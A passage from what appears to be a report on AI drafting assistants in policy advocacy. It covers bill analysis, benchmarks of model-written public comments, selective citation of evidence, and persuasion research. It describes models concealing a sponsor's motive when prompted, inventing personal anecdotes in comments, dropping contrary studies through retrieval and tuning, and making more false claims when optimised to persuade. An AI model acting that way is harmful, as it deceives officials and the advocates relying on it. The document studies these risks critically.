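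In an early test of how well a model could do this sorting, Nay (2023, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business. The model had to answer whether the bill was relevant to the company, explain why and rate its confidence. Its answers matched the labels for 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous version, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2%. When text-davinci-003 rated its confidence above 90, its accuracy rose to 79%, but it was that confident about 433 of the 485 pairs, so the rating did little to help a lobbyist decide which answers to check.

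Both models are long out of date, and Nay worked from summaries because processing full bills was expensive. Current tools work from the full text. Legisletter's *The AI Behind the Letter* describes a campaign service that extracts provisions, funding thresholds and deadlines from a bill or proposed regulation. For a regulation, it also suggests up to five groups who might comment and lists the provisions that affect each. For a student loan rule, it suggested borrowers, graduate students, parents, professional students and part-time workers. The maker gives no accuracy figures.

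### What two chatbots made of a defence bill

In an experiment, George Mason University's Baroni Center (2025) used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. The white paper says the models were "trained", but it describes prompting them. A spreadsheet paired each of the bill's 283 proposed repeals with ten questions and each of 30 recommendations with four more, making 2,950 prompts. One prompt asked for a section's intended and potential positive effects in under 500 words. The analysis also covered legislative history, unintended consequences, likely opponents and alternatives.

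A panel of procurement specialists and Senate Armed Services Committee staff reviewed the results. They liked the short explanations of what each part of the bill would do and the discussion of exemptions for companies that don't normally sell to the military. They also valued the discussion of sunset clauses, which make a requirement expire. The white paper credits that idea to the AI, although section 103 of the bill already set automatic sunsets for future reporting requirements.

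The reviewers also found a serious error. The AI analysis wrongly described Title 4 as increasing scrutiny of mergers and acquisitions. An advocacy group that relied on the analysis could have written a persuasive letter about a provision that did not exist. Policy on commercial products has gone back and forth for years, and the analysis failed to establish whether the bill would definitively change the law. One reviewer objected to its use of press releases, which in Washington are "almost always one-sided". Another noticed that the AI sounded authoritative when it lacked the information to answer.

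The Baroni Center did not count errors, so the experiment can't show how common they were. The panel caught the mistake about Title 4 because its members knew the bill, and one of them had been general counsel to the committee responsible for it. A volunteer at Quiet Mornings would have to compare the summary with the text to catch a mistake like that.

### A letter that argued against its own sponsor

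Once the assistant has the right provisions, it also needs its sponsor's goals for them. Nay found that naming the sponsor was not enough. He told text-davinci-003 that it was a lobbyist for Alkermes, a drug company, and asked for a "very persuasive letter" to the legislator who introduced a bill on Medicare drug prices. The letter was meant to win changes that would benefit the company, but it endorsed price negotiation and proposed further incentives for drug companies to negotiate, to keep prices in check.

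Nay then added to the prompt that the company generally did not want regulation and sought to maximise its profits. The second letter asked Medicare to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating, which suited Alkermes much better. But the new prompt also told the model to present the changes as serving broader purposes and not to admit that they were for the company's benefit. The letter still had the company's name on it, so a congressional aide could guess at the motive. This would be harder if the letter came from an organisation with a neutral name.

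### Comparing models with real commenters

Public comments allow a much larger test of which arguments a model chooses, because researchers can compare its output with what people and organisations submitted. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations and used some of them to build DOCKETBench, a benchmark covering 558 rulemakings and 43,371 distinct claims by commenters. The team, from Stanford, Cornell and New York University, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

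The researchers gave the model a numbered list of provisions and asked which comments members of the public were likely to submit, including the perspectives of industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. The test therefore measures how well a model anticipates arguments more than how well it makes them. The researchers summarize the benchmark's question slightly differently, as how a proposed rule should change.

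To score the answers, the researchers had a language model break the real comments into single claims, counting near-identical form letters once. For each claim from a tested model, software found up to three real claims on the same rule that were closest in meaning. GPT-4o mini then labelled each pair as same, related, different or opposing, and only "same" counted as a match. For example, if a tested model wrote that a 30-day deadline was too short for small manufacturers, a real comment that small factories could not comply in 30 days would be the same claim. A comment asking to exempt small factories would be related, and one calling 30 days ample would be opposing. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with 86.5% of the labels.

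Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched one made by a human commenter. GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, had the lowest share. Most of the other claims raised new points on subjects the commenters had discussed. These points may still be good ones, and the researchers do not assume the human comments are correct.

About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, such as saying that a provision lacked clarity, compared with 16% of human claims. Arguments from values such as fairness made up 4.5% of its claims and 26.6% of human ones, and it made almost no arguments from personal experience. It requested changes to a provision in 86% of its claims and opposed one in only 5%, while people opposed one in 30% of theirs. An advocacy group that wants an agency to drop a rule could easily end up with a list of suggestions for improving it. The models also addressed 78% to 99%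 of the provisions in a proposal, whereas human commenters together addressed 46%.

The writing itself was closer to the human comments. Between 65% and 82% of the models' stylistic features and ways of framing an argument matched those of real commenters on the same rule.

### Whose side the models took

To find out whom the models agreed with, Spangher and colleagues used the pairs in which a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing:

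agreement with a group = same ÷ (same + opposing)

If a model made the same point as unions in 40 such pairs and the opposite point in 60, its agreement with unions would be 40%. The measure leaves out everything the model didn't mention. The highest score, 68% for government (public bodies that submitted comments), therefore doesn't mean that a model reproduced two-thirds of government claims, though the paper's abstract could suggest this by describing the score as overlap with up to 68% of them. Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims addressed the same point as any real commenter, whether they agreed or not.

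| Model | Its claims that matched a real one | Agreement with government | Agreement with labour unions | Agreement with unions, personas added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 68% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 66% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 47% | 26% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 68% | 46% | 36% |

Four of the five models agreed with unions less than with any other group, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with expert organisations. GPT-5 agreed most with industry, at 68%, but its gap between groups was small enough that chance could explain part of it. Subject matter accounts for part of the lower agreement with unions. Three-quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and the models tended to take the opposing side on safety more often than on procedure or cost.

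The scores don't show that the models are more biased against unions than people are. Real commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups. According to the paper's main text, this gap was larger for the models, but the conclusion in an appendix, based on the available comparisons, is that the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters were. The appendix's conclusion is safer because the most direct comparison contained only six pairs involving a union. The judging model's "opposing" labels were also unreliable. Four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of them, although agreement with unions was still lower when two alternative judges scored it.

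The cause of the gap may not matter much to a union buying a drafting tool, because a model that defaults to the typical commenter's position is poorly suited to drafting arguments for anyone who holds an unpopular one.

### Voice without the arguments

The researchers then tried to correct the skew with personas. They ran each model seven times per rule, each time with a short description of a different kind of commenter. The union persona, for instance, focused on worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards. The share of the models' claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 points. The models covered more of the real claims, but mainly because four of the five wrote three to six times as many claims as before.

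The table's last column combines all seven personas, so it can't show whether the union persona took the unions' side. A separate comparison, more useful to an advocacy group, measured how often claims written as a given group matched real claims, relative to chance. The ratios were 1.04 to 1.15 for the persona's own group and 1.03 to 1.07 for other groups, where 1 means no more often than chance. The personas changed which side a model took, but telling it to write as a union made it hardly any better at finding what unions had actually argued.

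In some of the full-length comments, the models invented convincing personal details. Asked to write as a real member of the public would, GPT-5 described itself as a Midwestern small-business owner with a delivery fleet. GPT-5 mini, given the persona of an individual citizen, wrote about watching friends and cousins "pick up second jobs or leave town". Legisletter says its own tool will not invent a persona, a salary or an anecdote.

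These results suggest that a lightly customised assistant may write in a group's voice but make other people's arguments. Quiet Mornings, for example, might get a warm, neighbourly letter asking the council to clarify its compliance dates, when its members wanted to talk about a night-shift nurse who can't sleep.

But the benchmark tests that inference only indirectly. No advocacy group had tuned any of the five models, and a paragraph describing "advocacy organizations" in general covers groups that disagree with one another. The GPT-5 models ran at a low reasoning setting, and the newest of them dates from August 2025. Spangher and colleagues say their personas were minimal and that more elaborate prompting might do better.

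Their own test suggests that retrieval can help. When they gave GPT-5 facts taken from real comments on other rules, its share of matching claims rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, more than any persona achieved, though GPT-5 mini gained only 1.6 points. They conclude that the models lacked "information, not instruction". A group's old letters and reports contain such information, so an assistant that can retrieve them should include more of the group's arguments than one with only a persona. Fine-tuning on the same material might help too. Rozado's tuned models usually produced recommendations with the intended political leaning, but a recommendation can have that leaning and still omit the group's main point.

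An advocacy group could test its own assistant fairly easily by choosing a rule it has already commented on and keeping that comment out of the assistant's library and training examples. It would then ask both the tuned assistant and the general model it was built on to draft a comment on the rule. If the tuned draft sounds more like the group but contains no more of its points than the other draft, the tuning has changed only the style. A new group with no past comments, like Quiet Mornings, could instead write down its main points before seeing either draft.

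### Writing the legal text

A vague sentence in a letter makes the letter weaker, but inspectors and judges have to apply a vague sentence in an ordinance. Definitions need particular care because they determine what all the other sections cover. An assistant might write this one for Quiet Mornings:

> "Leaf blower" means a hand-held machine with a petrol engine that uses a stream of air to move leaves or other debris.

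The sentence is clear, and a volunteer could easily approve it. But "hand-held" leaves out the backpack and wheeled blowers that many gardening firms use, so much of the noise could legally continue. If the assistant instead wrote "any machine with a petrol engine used to clear leaves or other debris", the rule would cover backpack blowers, but also street sweepers and lawnmowers that collect leaves. The accompanying letter could call either version a ban on petrol leaf blowers.

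The verb in a definition can affect what a law covers. A guide from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel (2026), whose lawyers draft bills for members of the US House, lists "means" and "includes" among three important conventions. According to the California Globe, "means" gives a complete definition, while "includes" usually does not. If the ordinance said that "leaf blower" *includes* hand-held machines, a court might decide that it covered backpack models as well. The Office of the Federal Register's *Definitions* warns against definitions that conflict with ordinary usage, such as one that makes a helicopter an "airplane". The wider leaf-blower definition has the same problem, since a lawnmower's owner would have no reason to think a leaf-blower ban applied to her.

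The volunteers could test the wording by listing every machine they can think of and applying the definition to each. The assistant can help with the list, but the volunteers have to decide which machines they want to ban.

House lawyers have found similar mistakes in drafts that congressional staff and outside groups produced with Claude and ChatGPT. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises an August 2026 Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials. Mistakes included citing the wrong statutes and defining "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the House drafting office until 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice affects who benefits, because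 a deduction is worth nothing to someone with no taxable income.

These are officials' accounts and give no error rate. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber. But according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, staff who have AI draft a proposal no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply", so they may be less able to catch errors such as a wrong definition.

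A draft can also be correct but too cautious. An expert quoted in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* points out that models learn from existing laws and may reproduce past practice even when lawmakers want to depart from it. The Baroni Center is similarly concerned that staff will come to prefer small changes because AI is good at refining what already exists. Advocacy groups often want larger changes.

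### Fitting the draft to its reader

The last step is to adapt the document to its recipient, which Legisletter does using information about each legislator. A bill's sponsor gets thanks for introducing it and a push for a floor vote, a cosponsor gets thanks and a request to champion it publicly, and other legislators get arguments for cosponsoring it. The tone also changes with the legislator's party, chamber and policy interests. According to Quorum, Francis, of the American Immigration Council, instead used AI to make her outreach more neutral and fact-based before a bipartisan forum.

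Lobbyists have always emphasised different things to different people, and it isn't dishonest to tell one councillor about noise and another about workers' health. It becomes deceptive if the letters also contradict each other on the facts, for example if one says the ban will cost gardening firms nothing and another says they will need to buy new equipment. An assistant that writes each letter separately could do this without anyone intending it, and someone at Quiet Mornings would have to read the letters side by side to notice.

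Sometimes nobody seems to have read even one version closely. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary for other members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the summary's first line contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". According to The Next Web, Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that she had told her staff to double-check.

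## How a selection of true evidence can mislead

Someone in Luna's office could have caught the stray words by reading the first line of the summary. Close reading helps less when every sentence in a draft is true and every citation is real, but the draft leaves out the studies with contrary findings. A mission-tuned assistant can produce this kind of selective evidence even if nobody asks for it.

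### Three studies out of ten

Suppose researchers have published ten studies of whether banning petrol leaf blowers improves residents' health. Three found a benefit and seven found none. Suppose also that a study has a 0.6 chance of finding a benefit if bans work and a 0.2 chance if they don't, because studies can miss real effects and can find false ones by luck. A city official starts with an open mind, at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each study she sees changes her odds by the same rule:

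new odds = old odds × (probability of this result if bans work ÷ probability of this result if they don't)

A study that found a benefit multiplies her odds that bans work by 0.6/0.2, or 3. A study that found none multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or ½. If Quiet Mornings sends her the three favourable studies and she assumes they are the only studies, her odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and she is about 96% sure that bans work. If she sees all ten, her odds are 27 × (½)⁷, or about 0.21 to 1, and she is about 17% sure.

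The letter that made her 96% sure could contain only true statements, such as "Three studies have found that bans improve health." The claim "Research shows that bans improve health" is more doubtful, but an assistant could leave it out and she would be just as sure.

The probabilities here are invented, and the calculation treats the studies as independent and equally good, but the general problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If bans did nothing, a fifth of the studies would still find a benefit, so an advocate could expect three favourable ones among any fifteen. When a subject has been studied heavily, advocates can find real citations for almost any cause.

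### Where the other seven go

A dishonest volunteer could delete the seven studies from the folder, but an assistant can lose them one or two at a time, at four different points, without any one person deciding to hide them. In this illustration, the last column shows what the official would believe if she mistook the remaining studies for the whole literature.

| Stage | Studies left: benefit / no benefit | Official's belief that bans work |
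|---|---|---|
| Published research | 3 / 7 | 17% |
| Quiet Mornings' library | 3 / 4 | 63% |
| Passages the search returns | 3 / 2 | 87% |
| Draft written under the campaign prompt | 3 / 1 | 93% |
| Same draft from a model tuned on supporters' ratings | 3 / 0 | 96% |

The library is missing three studies because volunteers save what they come across, which is mostly studies that other campaigners have shared. The search then returns only the few passages closest to the request. If the request is for evidence that bans improve health, a paper that reports better health may well rank above one that reports "no significant change in respiratory admissions". Because the model is prompted for the strongest case, it omits one of the two remaining unfavourable studies and rebuts the other. If the group has also tuned the model on ratings from supporters who preferred drafts without awkward concessions,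 the model omits the last one too. Each missing study doubles the official's odds that bans improve health.

Safeguards that keep an answer accurate may not reveal that evidence is missing. Faunalytics' *AI Usage Policy*, updated in May 2026, explains that no staff member reviews the Lens's answers before they appear, so the group has tried to build accuracy into the system. The Lens links every answer to the library entries behind it and is instructed to state when the library lacks relevant research. That instruction should work well when the library has nothing on a subject, but it would not help if the library had only three of ten relevant studies, because the search would succeed and nothing would indicate a gap. An advocate who followed the links would find only that the Lens had described those three studies accurately.

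### Why hiding evidence ought to fail

Economists have an argument that a sensible reader can't be fooled this way. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any piece but can't misreport it, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. She then assumes that whatever he withholds is as bad as it could be, since he would have shown her anything better, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 paper on warranties.

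Suppose the official knows that ten studies exist and that Quiet Mornings has all of them. A group with ten favourable studies would show all ten, so that she wouldn't mistake it for a group with nine. A group with nine would then show nine, to avoid looking like a group with eight, and so on down. When Quiet Mornings shows three, she therefore concludes that the other seven found no benefit. She ends up at 17%, the same as if she had seen all ten, so the group gains nothing by leaving out the seven.

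The argument holds only if the official knows what the group could have shown her. In Milgrom's model the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a version in which the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data the salesman has, but doesn't explore it. Officials usually can't verify that number either. Nobody tells the city official that there are ten studies, so she can't notice that seven are missing.

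The official who receives the letter may not know that the assistant selects evidence. The volunteer who sends it may not know either, and could reasonably believe that the assistant surveyed the research and reported what it found. Unlike the salesman in Milgrom's model, who always knows what he is hiding, this volunteer has been misled too, and will say no in good faith if the official asks whether there is any contrary evidence.

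In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of items, and Milgrom proved that there is then an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The official with time for three studies is in a similar position. If she knows that a group picked the best three of ten, she learns only that at least three found a benefit. There is a 99% chance of that if bans work and a 32% chance if they don't, so she should be about 75% sure that they work. If the group picked from fifty studies, it could almost certainly have found three favourable ones either way, so she should stay at 50%.

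### How sceptical readers are in practice

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in this situation, using 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had 45% A's and 10% D's, and the yellow urn had 10% A's and 45% D's. The sender showed some of the balls to a receiver, who estimated the chance that the urn was red. Receivers earned more, on average, for accurate estimates, and senders earned more for high ones. In one version the sender drew ten balls and could show up to three, the same numbers as in the leaf-blower example.

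Most senders showed the best balls they had drawn. Receivers expected this and became more sceptical, but not enough. When the sender had drawn only one ball, receivers who saw an A put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had chosen that A from fifty balls, they still put it at 64%. For three-ball messages of the same average quality, receivers lowered their estimates by about 25 points when the sender had drawn ten balls rather than three, and by 28 points when the sender had drawn fifty. Given how senders actually chose, receivers should have lowered their estimates by about 31 and 43 points.

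Unlike an official, these receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and they saw the full draw after each of 30 rounds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in another experiment that without repeated feedback, many people are not suspicious enough of what a sender leaves out. A city official may decide on leaf blowers once in her career and never learn which studies the letter omitted.

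A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", avoided showing balls that would suggest the urn was red when it was yellow, and often showed their worst ones. They made up 9% of senders in the three-of-ten version, where their restraint nearly halved their earnings, to an average of 32 points a round against 60 for the senders who always showed their best. Some human advocates may well be like this. If an assistant selects the evidence for them, they lose the chance to hold back, unless someone has instructed the assistant to show the same restraint. The deception-averse senders also knew the true colour of the urn, so they knew when their selection would mislead. An advocate who sincerely believes that bans improve health would not see a selection of evidence for that view as misleading, and so would not have the same reason to hold back.

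The experiment also suggests that requiring a minimum amount of evidence would achieve little, because senders with ten or fifty balls already used nearly all the space they had. If a council told every group to cite at least three studies, each group would cite three that favoured its own position.

### When opponents correct each other

Advocates can reply that they aren't supposed to be neutral. The landscapers' trade association will send the council the other seven studies, and the official will end up with all ten. Courts and much of the law on free speech work on a similar principle.

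The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe an earlier result by Milgrom and Roberts that competition between interested parties brings out all the information if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, and that a sophisticated, well-informed one may not need it. Competition is therefore least reliable as a correction for the officials who most depend on it.

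The condition can fail in several ordinary ways. The people who would object to the leaf-blower ban may be self-employed gardeners with no association and no time to read a proposal. Both sides may also want to withhold the same fact. Suppose a study found that limiting blowers to four hours a day gives residents most of the benefit of a ban. Quiet Mornings wants a ban and the landscapers want no restriction, so neither has a reason to mention it. Finding and presenting evidence also costs money, and each side may do less if it expects the other to do it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that when disclosure is costly, an additional advocate can leave the decision-maker worse off. Drafting assistants might help by making disclosure cheaper, including for the gardeners.

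Opponents may also cite research on different questions, so that neither side's evidence counters the other's. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, compared the scientific papers cited in US congressional committee documents and in publications by 121 ideological think tanks. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited on both the Democratic or left-leaning side and the Republican or right-leaning side. This is partly because many papers were cited by only one document and so couldn't be shared. But if party had played no role in who cited what, about 12 to 13% would have been shared. Among papers with at least two citations, left- and right-leaning think tanks shared 20.5%, against an expected 50.6%.

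In a newer count, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found a combined overlap of 6.7%, against an expected 14.1%. Shared papers were relatively common on taxation, healthcare costs and drug prices, and sparse on environmental governance and on race and gender. An animal or climate group would therefore find less common ground in the literature than a group working on drug pricing.

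Differences in the issues the parties work on explain only part of the gap. When Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles, the overlap remained about as low. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost exclusively on employment and the supply of labour. Of the 62 papers they cited in total, only one appeared in both documents. Both may have reported every paper accurately. A legislator who read both would learn about two effects of the policy but would not see either side answer the other's evidence. An assistant whose library contains only one side's briefs will start from that side's choice of questions.

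### What commenters already cite

Selection by assistants has to be compared with how commenters already select evidence. The best recent measure is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which covers 40 dockets on artificial intelligence at 10 US federal agencies. It analysed 2,664 of 13,698 comments, after removing short ones, mass-campaign duplicates and a few other categories. A language model extracted the citations, and in a test sample it found between 81% and 90% of those that human readers had marked. The study didn't separate comments drafted with AI, so it is a baseline for current practice and not strictly for people working without AI.

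In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies gave more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations gave 1.7 times as many. Individuals gave 38% fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations often represent the same firms, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the firms' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms draw on informal sources and leave legal sources to their associations.

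Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once. But just 38 of them (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) accounted for 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that industry relied more on its own evidence. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Businesses did differ in one exploratory result. When they cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

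Citing one's own work narrows the evidence, though it isn't dishonest, and a group that has studied leaf blowers for ten years may have the best data. An assistant that retrieves from a folder of its sponsor's reports will tend to cite them often. A sponsor could easily move from the typical commenter's citation habits to those of the 38 without noticing.

Tran and colleagues interpret these habits using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate backs a particular policy and offers evidence to narrow the choice towards it. An honest broker tries to widen the choice by presenting diverse views and findings. Quiet Mornings is an issue advocate when it asks for a ban. It would be an honest broker if it told the council what research has found about bans, limits on hours, noise standards and subsidies for battery models, and left the council to choose. Both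 roles are legitimate, but problems arise when an issue advocate appears to be an honest broker.

The study's data are too limited to support its conclusion that businesses act as issue advocates and civil society groups act as honest brokers. The conclusion rests on civil society groups citing every kind of source at two to three times the business rate. But a group can cite court cases, government reports and journal articles that all favour the same policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments endorsed or how they used each citation. They also describe civil society commenters as "drawing on whatever sources support their position", which is how an issue advocate behaves.

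The number and variety of citations will become even weaker evidence of balance as more people use drafting assistants. A long reference list used to show at least that someone had spent time on the subject. An assistant can now assemble thirty real citations in a few minutes that all support the same position.

### Duties of candour

Lawyers are advocates, but they must disclose some material that hurts their case. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly all US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must tell the court about legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows is directly against her client, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. This duty covers law and not facts, so she does not generally have to volunteer a damaging study. But in a hearing where the other side is absent and cannot correct her, she must tell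 the judge all the material facts she knows, including the unfavourable ones. The rules therefore let lawyers present facts selectively only when the other side is there to respond.

Researchers hold themselves to a broader standard. Those who write a systematic review, which is meant to collect all the research on a question, should explain how they searched, set out in advance which studies would qualify, report how many they excluded and why, and declare who paid for the work. Peer reviewers and journals enforce these norms unevenly, and many published papers fall short. But a reader can at least see what the researchers say they looked for, which the official with three studies cannot do.

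Most policy advocates have neither duty. The lawyers' rules apply in part to a lawyer who represents a client at an official hearing of a legislature or agency, but not to a campaigner who appears alongside the lawyer. In general, a volunteer, a think-tank analyst or a lobbyist who is not a lawyer may send an official three favourable studies without mentioning seven others, though outright falsehoods are treated differently.

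There are good reasons not to impose a legal duty against omitting evidence. A small group can't be expected to know the whole literature, and punishing omissions would deter the residents public comment is meant to include. Officials would also have to decide which omissions were serious, and could easily be harsher on groups they disliked. Farina and colleagues doubt that a direct ban on selection would be enforceable, because selection is hard to detect.

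Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a group with a capable assistant. A volunteer with one free evening might honestly find only the three studies that other campaigners had shared. An assistant with access to a research database can search for the opposite result in a few more minutes. If Quiet Mornings sets up a tool to look only for support, the group's ignorance of the other seven studies is partly a choice. That seems a fair reason to expect more of the group, even if no law requires it.

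### What an honest draft would contain

An honest advocacy draft can still ask for the ban. It has to tell the official what she would need to know to discount the argument properly. Quiet Mornings might write:

> We found ten studies of whether these bans improve residents' health. Three found a benefit and seven did not. We have attached the full list and our search terms. We give the seven less weight because most were too small to detect the effect we would expect. If the council disagrees on that point, we ask it to consider the ban on grounds of noise alone.

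The most useful words are "ten studies" and "seven did not", because Milgrom's argument fails when the reader doesn't have this count. A one-page brief is too short to discuss ten studies, but there is room to say how many there are, and an aide can check the number against the attached list.

If the claim about small studies is true, the group can disclose all ten studies and still make a strong case. Suppose the seven were so small that each had a 70% chance of finding nothing even if bans work, compared with 80% if they don't. Each one then multiplies the official's odds by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, instead of by ½. After all ten studies she is about 91% sure that bans work. The group has moved her nearly as far as it would have by hiding the seven, but the landscapers can now read the studies and dispute whether they were too small, so the official can find out before she votes if that claim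 is wrong.

A draft should also say when research it cites is the group's own. It should mention serious alternatives, such as a limit on hours, at least to explain why the group prefers a ban. It doesn't have to give every alternative equal space, since the group doesn't claim to be neutral.

The first Quiet Mornings prompt tells the assistant to acknowledge and answer studies that weaken the case. This is a good start, but the assistant can acknowledge only the studies that reach it. The group would also need to search outside its own library, repeat each search for the opposite finding, and have the assistant record how many studies it found and how many it dropped at each stage. A volunteer could then compare the record with the draft and, if the assistant found ten studies but the draft cites only three, ask about the other seven.

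The incentives to cite evidence selectively are mixed. Furnas and Wang found that think-tank documents citing at least some research used by both parties received about 37% more citations from other policy documents, after adjusting for factors such as the think tank, year and topic. The difference was 65% for right-leaning think tanks and 26% for left-leaning ones. This is a correlation, and better analysts may be more likely both to cite widely used research and to write briefs that others want to cite. These citations also measure influence among people who write policy documents, who are more likely than a busy councillor to notice what a brief has left out.

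## False claims and invented sources

Quiet Mornings could mislead the city official with three real studies, but its assistant could also tell her things that are false. A model trained or instructed to persuade tends to make more factual claims and get more of them wrong. A model asked to back up a point may also invent a source or misdescribe a real one. A sponsor can reduce the errors that come from persuasion by tuning the assistant differently, but someone has to look up the references to catch a bad citation.

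### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest body of evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation averaging nine minutes, and were compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one for accuracy. Its scores for a sample of 198 messages, all from a single model, correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

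The team used two methods to make models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Second, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. An organisation could use Open Paws' two grading models in much the same way.

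Persuasion training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Picking the best of 12 replies raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Across the open models, this method added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations produced no measurable gain in persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. A sponsor that trains its assistant on good past letters may therefore run less risk of making false claims than one that selects drafts for their effect, although this comparison covered only two models.

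The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts. The most effective told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that told the model to listen first, or to appeal to the participant's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The information prompt asked for high-quality facts, yet it lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models:

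| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. Across all conditions, the AI made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. With the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, it made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or six or seven false claims.

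A sponsor can have this problem without doing any persuasion training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. An advocacy group's letters could therefore become more convincing and less reliable when its supplier changes the underlying model, as Change Agent regularly does, even if the group keeps the same prompt and library.

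### Why a large number of claims persuades

Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Someone in the middle of a conversation has little chance to check twenty statements, and a long list of facts may look like a strong case. Making more claims also gives a model more chances to raise the one argument that matters to that person. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

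Making a claim false doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many factual claims. If so, an advocacy group could remove the false ones without losing much persuasive power.

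Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes AI agents whose makers told them to invent plausible statistics. These agents shifted people's positions more than ordinary human arguments did. But they also personalised their arguments, and they were compared with human arguments, so the result can't show how much the invented statistics contributed.

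### The contest with expert persuaders

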